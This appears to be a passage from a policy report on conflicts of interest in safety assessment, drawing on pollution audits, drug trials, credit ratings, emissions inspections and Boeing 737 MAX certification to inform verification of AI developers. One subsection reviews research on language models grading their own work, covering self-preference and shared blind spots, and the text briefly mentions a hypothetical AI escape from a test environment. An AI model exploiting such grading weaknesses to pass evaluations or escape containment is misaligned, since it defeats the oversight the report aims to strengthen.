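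The minimum amount of cover is therefore crucial, and private insurers may not have enough capital for the worst cases. Once a disaster has exhausted an insurer's funds, further harm costs the insurer nothing more, so it has little reason to prevent that harm. Insurers also usually price a risk from past losses, and there is almost no record of catastrophic AI accidents. They might charge so much that only the richest developers could afford cover, or they might compete for business with prices based on optimistic guesses.

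A liability insurer also has no reason to worry about harm for which its client would not have to pay. In the hypothetical escape from a test environment, for example, the developer might have owed the victim no duty of care. A legislature that wanted insurers to police developers would probably first have to make developers liable for the relevant harms, perhaps even without proof of negligence.

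Insurers would still need someone to test the models, and they might hire the same specialists that developers would otherwise hire as verifiers. Those specialists would then work for a client that loses money if they miss a danger. A legislature could combine the two schemes by requiring verifiers to carry insurance against their negligence, as EU law generally requires of notified bodies. A verifier that passed unsafe models would then face higher premiums, but only if injured people could sue it successfully.

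## Controlled experiments on assessors with a stake in the result

Researchers can learn little about the effect of payment by comparing assessors that companies choose and pay with more independent ones, because companies that choose strict assessors may differ from other companies in many ways. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the arrangements by lot. The groups are then similar on average, so a large difference in accuracy probably comes from the arrangement.

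### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

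The rules included substantial safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements they reported.

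The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the normal system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called *back-checks*.
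4. In the second year they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the normal system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the limit for airborne particles, most of them narrowly. The back-checks found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, 29 percentage points lower than the auditors' figure.

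The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the drop did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

These averages give rough estimates of how lenient the auditors were. Auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that were really over the limit under the normal system, and at least 14% under the new one. The estimate for the normal system is less certain because the colleges gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so they did not visit a purely random sample.

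Plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

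Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed conduct mainly where a bad result was expensive. An honest audit of an AI developer might likewise change little if nobody acts on its findings.

### Why no single element gets the credit

Each treated plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each element contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably not have worked alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and invent the readings as before. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

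The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. This is consistent with bonuses making reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The Gujarat results therefore give only limited support to laws that adopt one piece of the package. Illinois's ban on result-based fees, for example, still leaves AI developers free to choose a lenient auditor. The results give more support to the proposal that a state assign and test verifiers itself, although back-checkers could begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. The experiment compared two kinds of outside assessor, and no plants assessed themselves, so it cannot show whether an internal unit would have done better or worse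 than an auditor the plant had hired.

### Sincere but biased judgments

Unlike an auditor who invents a reading, a biased safety team might believe everything it writes. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether taking one side changes what people privately believe.

Their first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they worked for a potential outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4% of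 the time. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

These auditors had more reason than most to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. The consent form they signed was also titled "Auditor independence and bias". Even so, merely imagining a different client appears to have affected their decisions. Because the cases had no agreed answers, the experiment cannot show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's were too strict.

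The second experiment had a better benchmark, a company valuation of $14 million set by a panel of finance and accounting professors. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four. In each group, one person wanted to buy the company, one wanted to sell it, and each had an agent. After advising their clients, each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the panel's.

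The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. A wish to please a client cannot explain the gap, since no client would see these figures and the agents earned more for accurate valuations. The agents also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

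Agents paid a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than agents who shared their client's profits or hoped for more work. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee. The bias appeared again, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. These null results are weak evidence, because each combination of role and treatment had only about nine agents, but they give some reason to doubt that a fixed salary is enough to make an internal assessor impartial.

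Rewards for accuracy seem to have worked in Gujarat and failed in the laboratory. The amounts were very different, and $3 may have been too little to motivate much effort. But the two groups may also have been wrong for different reasons. A bonus gives a dishonest auditor a reason to stop lying, but it doesn't show someone who sincerely holds a biased opinion which way to correct it. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

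Self-serving beliefs do not appear in every experiment, which is a reason not to treat them as universal. In a game that Di Tella and colleagues published in 2015, people who could take more money from a partner thought worse of their partners, as if to justify themselves. A later attempt to replicate the result failed, although its sample was large enough to detect the original effect. The game did not involve auditing, however.

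### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Disclosure is a common response to such conflicts, and Illinois requires it of AI auditors. It is supposed to lead readers to discount what they read.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 student participants estimated how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw from a distance for about ten seconds. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. In one group, advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if it was too high, and the estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

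| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice by up to $2.50 more when warned, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were so scattered that the typical error grew. Estimators also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

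Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Almost everyone underestimated the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and a hidden conflict did the estimators no measurable harm. A second experiment, with 261 people, therefore used the sale prices of local houses, which people could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000 and those with a disclosed one suggested $255,000.

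*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. According to FORRT's entry of the same title in an online atlas of replications, Sunita Sah replicated the finding about advisers in 2019 but found little or no direct effect on the people they advised.

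Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased because it made advisers more aware of the norms around them. Advice improved where the norm was to put clients first and got worse where it was to look after oneself. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the objection is reasonable because real conflicts seldom make bad advice so easy to recognise.

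Disclosing conflicts of interest may not affect professional readers' judgments. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of 838 reviewers for a medical journal would see authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. According to a Carnegie Mellon University article on the trial (Maderer, 2019), seeing the disclosures had no effect on reviewers' recommendations, even when authors had declared a conflict.

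All these experiments concern the disclosure of an interest, which gives readers a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show them how far to adjust. If a developer publishes the underlying test results, however, a competent reader can check the conclusion against them. A system card would probably help readers more by reporting failed tests than by listing its authors' shareholdings.

### AI models that grade their own work

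Safety tests can produce far more text than people have time to read, so developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. This is also much cheaper than human grading. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), automatic scoring cost $77.81, while human scoring would have cost an estimated $5,000 to $7,500.

An AI model that grades answers has no salary or shares to protect, but it may still score its own answers too generously, which researchers call *self-preference*. Panickssery and colleagues reported an influential early finding of self-preference in 2024. Early studies had difficulty separating this bias from accurate grading, because a strong model that gives its own answers higher marks than a weak model's may simply have written better answers.

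Researchers have since tried several ways to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' true quality. If a model gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the gold score is also 8, the high mark is not evidence of bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compares answers of roughly equal quality and checks whether the grader departs from a neutral baseline when one of them is its own.

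*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates self-preference from confusion. A question that a model has answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so it may also grade badly and vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. The paper therefore measures how often the model votes for a similar model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only votes for its own answer above that rate as self-preference. If a grader chose its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only five percentage points would count.

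*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM graders did not favour their own work when they did not know whose work they were scoring. After controls for quality and for each grader's general severity, they scored their own work slightly lower than others' work. When the work was labelled, graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. The experiment used selections instead of passages of writing, so style could not reveal the source. Hiding names may reduce bias less when a grader is reading long answers in its own style.

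Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found graders preferred models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality, and another study in which graders favoured models that behaved like them. It also cites evidence that changing the order of two answers can change which one a grader prefers.

When a developer grades its model with the same model or a close relative, shared blind spots may matter more than self-preference in the strict sense. If a model gives dangerous chemical advice because it does not recognise the danger, a copy of the model will probably miss it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* would rightly exclude much of this effect from its measure of bias, but the dangerous answer would still pass. Hiding the model's name would not help, because the grader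 would still not know the advice was dangerous.

A developer can reduce both problems by removing names, using graders from unrelated model families and having experts re-mark a random sample, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. If it publishes how often the experts disagreed with the grader, and in which direction, outsiders can judge how reliable the automatic scores are. The same check would be useful for Anthropic's ratings of how much of its own research Claude leads, since Claude helped produce them.

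### How far the results apply to safety teams

Random assignment gives good evidence that an arrangement caused a difference among the people or models in the experiment. The difference could be larger or smaller elsewhere, and frontier safety teams are unlike all three groups.

Gujarat's auditors measured chemicals against numerical limits, and another team could repeat the measurement days later. Some measurements in a safety assessment can be repeated in the same way, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and back-checks could work well for them. But no instrument can measure whether safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk of a catastrophe. That judgment is more like those in the ambiguous accounting cases, where affiliation had a modest effect and accuracy was difficult to reward because nobody knew the right answer.

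The bias could be larger or smaller in a safety team than in these experiments. The volunteers spent a short session in their roles for a few dollars, while safety staff may work beside the model's builders for years and own shares in the company. But many safety researchers chose the job because they worry about dangerous AI, and their reputations may suffer if they miss something. Neither the students nor the volunteers had comparable reasons to be careful. The experiments on AI graders are closer in subject, but in many of them the grader picks the better of two ordinary answers, which is easier than judging whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

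No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned safety staff at frontier developers to different assessment arrangements. Researchers could run a fairly cheap one by giving staff from several companies the same anonymous test results, telling half of them that their own employer had built the model and half that a rival had, and comparing how many in each group would approve its release. This would measure the effect of affiliation on the most relevant group of assessors, but not the effect of pressure from a launch date or a chief executive.

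## Studies of records from self-assessed and client-paid inspections

Inspection records cover far more cases than an experiment can, and the assessors in them were doing their ordinary jobs with their own income at stake. But the assessors were not randomly assigned to companies, so differences in results may come from the companies rather than the assessors.

### Food additives that their makers declare safe

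American law lets a company decide for itself that a substance is safe to put in food. In 1958 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food additives before sale, but exempted substances, such as vinegar and flour, that qualified experts "generally recognize as safe" (GRAS). The FDA has read the exemption as allowing a manufacturer to decide that a substance is GRAS without telling anyone.

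A manufacturer may still send the FDA a voluntary notice. If the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has "no questions", which is an opinion and not an approval. If the FDA raises a problem, the manufacturer can ask it to stop the review and can keep selling the substance (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023, *Out of balance*).

In 2013 Neltner and colleagues published a study of who made the safety judgments in 451 of these notices, filed between 1997 and 2012. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), the manufacturer's own employees made 22% of the judgments, employees of a consulting firm it had selected made 13%, and expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm made 64%. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

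Neltner and colleagues counted conflicts of interest but did not test whether any of the additives was harmful, so a panel of regular consultants could have been right every time. Several food safety experts challenged the study, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. The same names may recur simply because few toxicologists specialise in food ingredients, so any manufacturer that wants a competent panel will hire the same ones. However, the sample contains only judgments that companies chose to show the FDA. At least 1,000 substances had reached the market without a notice by 2011, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), and companies were presumably less willing to submit their weakest cases.

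In 2017 draft guidance on choosing panels, the FDA advised companies to avoid their former employees, people whose research was part of the evidence, and standing panels whose members might come to think alike. Matouskova and colleagues examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. Panels made 57% of the judgments, manufacturers' employees 30% and consultants' employees 13%. Seven people filled 46% of the 732 panel seats, and a managing partner of one consulting firm sat on panels that her own firm had convened. None of the panels from 2018 to 2020 followed the guidance, and they looked no different from earlier ones. The researchers worked from the notices, so they could have missed vetting that a company did privately, but the repeat appointments that the FDA had warned against were easy to see in the notices.

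The system may soon become less secretive. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports that for nearly 70 years companies have been able to put new ingredients on the market without informing the FDA. In August 2026, the agency proposed to make most notices compulsory. National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that a notice would have to describe the ingredient, how much of it people are likely to eat, and the scientific support for calling it safe. Companies would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect. For ingredients already on sale, they could file a shorter notice without the underlying safety data.

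Under the proposal, companies would still assess their own ingredients, but they would have to show the assessment to the FDA. They could still sell an ingredient before and during the FDA's review. Even a company that ignored the rule could keep selling, though the FDA would consider the missing notice when deciding which products to investigate, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). It is unclear whether the FDA has the legal authority to demand notices or enough staff to read them. Public comments are due by 9 December 2026.

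### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Records from medicine come closer to measuring whether a stake in the result changes the result. Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products, and researchers can compare the findings with those of trials funded by others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pools 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

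Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 37%. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality. They found only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show a difference.

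Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies randomly assigned and kept track of patients about as well as independent studies did, and were better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving which treatment.

The best alternative explanation is that companies choose which trials to pay for. A company that has spent heavily on early research may fund a large trial only when it expects the drug to succeed, and a high success rate would then reflect good forecasting. But a company can also choose a comparison that is very likely to favor its drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can pass every standard check of its methods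 without showing doctors whether a competitor's drug works better.

Neither explanation accounts for another Cochrane finding, that the conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results. A better drug should produce better results, but it gives researchers no reason to write conclusions that depart from those results. The 17% figure comes from only six papers. If it is right, readers of a sponsored study should trust its tables more than its summary, and the same caution seems sensible with a developer's system card.

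### Credit ratings and the value of access

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, but its competitor S&P did not do so until July 1974. So for about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did, but afterward the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974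 dollars.

A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. The rise was also limited to bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

But higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) uses the same change in payment and reaches a conclusion much more favorable to issuer-paid ratings. Companies may give an agency they have hired information that they would withhold from one paid by investors. The study found that companies given more optimistic ratings by issuer-paid agencies went on to make higher profits. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate than investor-paid ones at predicting default, and gave earlier warning of it.

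These results are compatible, since an agency could learn more about its clients and still favour them slightly. The findings on default are good evidence that access gave agencies useful information. However, better information does not obviously explain why only the bonds with the most money at stake received higher ratings, unless their issuers were also the most forthcoming.

Making investors pay for credit ratings would not remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies for an investor favoured ratings that suited that investor's position. This bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

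### Garages that compete for customers

Accuracy is easier to judge when a test has a definite pass mark. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by being lenient. Most also sell repairs, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

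In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests that 11,423 garages performed between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, after adjustments for the car's age, mileage, make, model and neighbourhood.

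That is small next to the 93% of cars that pass, but it is more than 1% of the cars that fail. Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. This figure does not cover all leniency, since a garage with no close competitor might also pass dirty cars. Earlier studies of an older test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

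Bennett and colleagues used a quirk in the rules to test whether garages in busy areas pass more cars because they see cleaner cars or have more time to fix them. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets several internal checks. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two of these checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, so the trick was easier with older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Cleaner cars or spare time would not easily explain that difference.

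Bennett and colleagues still caution that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Recent evidence from Chile, where the authorities can limit the number of vehicle inspectors in each market, also suggests that competition leads to leniency. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds that misreporting appears as soon as inspectors have to compete. Giving each market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and cut emissions substantially, without making the service worse. Inspectors could still compete beforehand for the right to serve the market. This is a working paper, but it adds support to the idea that the state, not the developer, should choose an AI auditor.

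The New York records also include about 440 garages that were true self-assessors. They belonged to city governments, universities, utilities and similar organisations, and tested only those organisations' own vehicles. These garages were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Among garages without a close neighbour, their pass rate was about 4.3 percentage points lower than that of garages open to the public, after the same adjustments.

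Bennett and colleagues used these fleet garages only to check their theory of competition, and the comparison has weaknesses. Police cars and utility vans probably have more wear than their mileage suggests. A city also loses little by failing its own van, which it can repair and retest, whereas an AI developer loses much more by failing its flagship model. Even so, the fleet garages are a useful counterexample to the assumption that an organisation must be more lenient with itself than an outsider it pays would be.

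The mechanics who did the inspections earned an hourly wage almost regardless of results, and undercover investigations seldom found them taking bribes. Yet Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research showing that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. Leniency thus seems to have been a policy of the business, and a rule like the EU's limits on pay inside notified bodies would not address it.

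### Factory audits and the people who do them

Large companies often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions, and auditors visit the factories to check. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined what made these auditors more or less likely to report violations. Their sample covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, according to a 2021 summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel, also titled *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*.

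Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that training in auditing made a significant difference but general education did not.

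Suppliers were not assigned a payer at random, and those that volunteer to pay for an audit may be better run. A factory that a team has visited before may also have corrected the problems the team found the first time. Such differences between factories are a plausible explanation for the results on payment and repeat visits. They are a less plausible explanation for the results on training and experience, because buyers would have to send their best auditors to the worst factories, which some buyers may do.

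The findings on training are evidence that competence matters as well as independence. A strict rotation rule could increase independence but reduce competence, because it replaces inspectors who know the site with inspectors who do not. In the factory records, however, inspectors who were familiar with a site reported fewer violations, so the benefit of sending new inspectors may outweigh the loss of local knowledge.

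### Companies that report their own violations

Some self-assessments do lead to better behaviour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that find violations themselves, report them promptly and correct them. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that after facilities used this policy, regulators inspected them less, and the facilities improved their legal compliance and environmental performance.

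The improvement in environmental performance is more reassuring than the fall in recorded violations, which could simply mean that fewer inspectors were looking. The main alternative explanation is again selection. A company that reports its own violations may already have hired a better environmental manager or decided to clean up, in which case the report is a sign of improvement and not its cause. This may not matter much to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, because a reliable sign is useful whatever produced it, but it matters a great deal to a legislature that hopes to improve reluctant companies by encouraging them to report their own violations.

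Short and Toffel's related study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators were watching them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor records, which most needed to police themselves, were less likely to keep the promise.

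The EPA's policy also helps by reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations, because a failing verdict is informative even when the assessor is lenient. The studies give much less reason to believe a company that inspects itself and reports no problems.

### Patterns across the industries

Raters and inspectors tended to be more lenient when they had more business to lose. S&P's ratings rose for the bonds that mattered most to its income or its clients, and garages became more lenient when customers could go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues did not find this effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to shop around. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings rose when a third agency began competing with Moody's and S&P. If several AI auditors compete for a handful of very large developers, losing one client could cost an auditor much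 of its income, so the pressure to be lenient could be greater than it was on the garages.

Leniency also appeared where the rules left room for it. Garages passed a higher share of cars whose tests were easier to cheat, and industry-funded researchers wrote conclusions that departed from their results. AI developers may likewise show more bias in choosing which dangers to test for than in reporting scores.

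The effect of familiarity between assessors and clients is harder to interpret. Factory auditors reported fewer problems on return visits, and the food industry kept hiring the same experts, but closer contact seems to have helped rating agencies predict default. This may be because ratings can be checked later. Investors can see whether a bond defaults, and they remember which agency was wrong. Nobody keeps a comparable record for panels that call an additive safe, because illness that takes years to develop is difficult to trace to one ingredient.

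## Accident investigations where the assessor was not independent

After a disaster, investigators can often obtain emails and test results that inspection records never include, and use them to try to tell whether a bad assessment came from a conflict of interest or from a lack of skill, staff or information. Boeing employees made many of the official safety findings on the 737 MAX airliner. The manufacturer of the PIP breast implants paid the firm that certified them. The regulator of the Fukushima nuclear plant was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

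### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. Congress allows it to delegate much of the work, including to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, under a scheme called *Organization Designation Authorization*. The House of Representatives investigated Boeing's unit for 18 months, and Democratic staff wrote up the results in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Certification works roughly as follows:

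1. Boeing proposes a design and a plan for showing that it meets the FAA's requirements.
2. The FAA decides which findings to delegate. It should keep those on new or safety-critical features.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. For each delegated item, a member of the unit decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and certifies the design if it meets the minimum standards.

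Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 unit members. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the present system, which came fully into use in 2009, Boeing appointed the members with little FAA involvement, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the regulator. The change was partly meant to reduce the number of enquiries FAA engineers had to handle.

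The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91.

### What the unit knew about the software

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that crashed, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

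Boeing's shareholders later sued over safety information that had not reached the board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found similar gaps between the unit and the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four unit members learned of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
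- In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A unit member agreed.
- In 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test flight, a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed both concerns, and neither reached the FAA.

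Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, and Southwest had ordered 200 planes.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, though the committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. According to Courthouse News, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification had not.

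### Pressure, staffing and missing information

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. An international panel of regulators also found signs of such pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that the unit's structure did not ensure adequate independence.

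These findings show that members felt pressure, but they do not show that pressure explains any particular silence about MCAS. Unit members generally had no duty to pass such concerns to the FAA, so even an independent engineer following the same rules might have stayed silent.

The unit seems to have had the necessary skill. Its members asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation, the two weaknesses that mattered most in the crashes. The main failure came afterwards, when colleagues on the same project explained the concerns away and the members had no easy route to anyone outside it. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety staff can report their doubts only to managers who want to launch.

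The FAA was short of staff. The international panel counted 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 62 members of Boeing's unit, and only six of the engineers were senior. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some were new to the work.

The FAA was also subject to industry pressure, and making a government employee the assessor does not help much if the company can influence the test. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported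 that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator trials of pilots' reaction times during the tests to return the 737 MAX to service.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed several of the rules that had failed. The FAA must now approve individual unit members, who may speak to it directly, and company supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can move the flight controls without pilot input. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical features.

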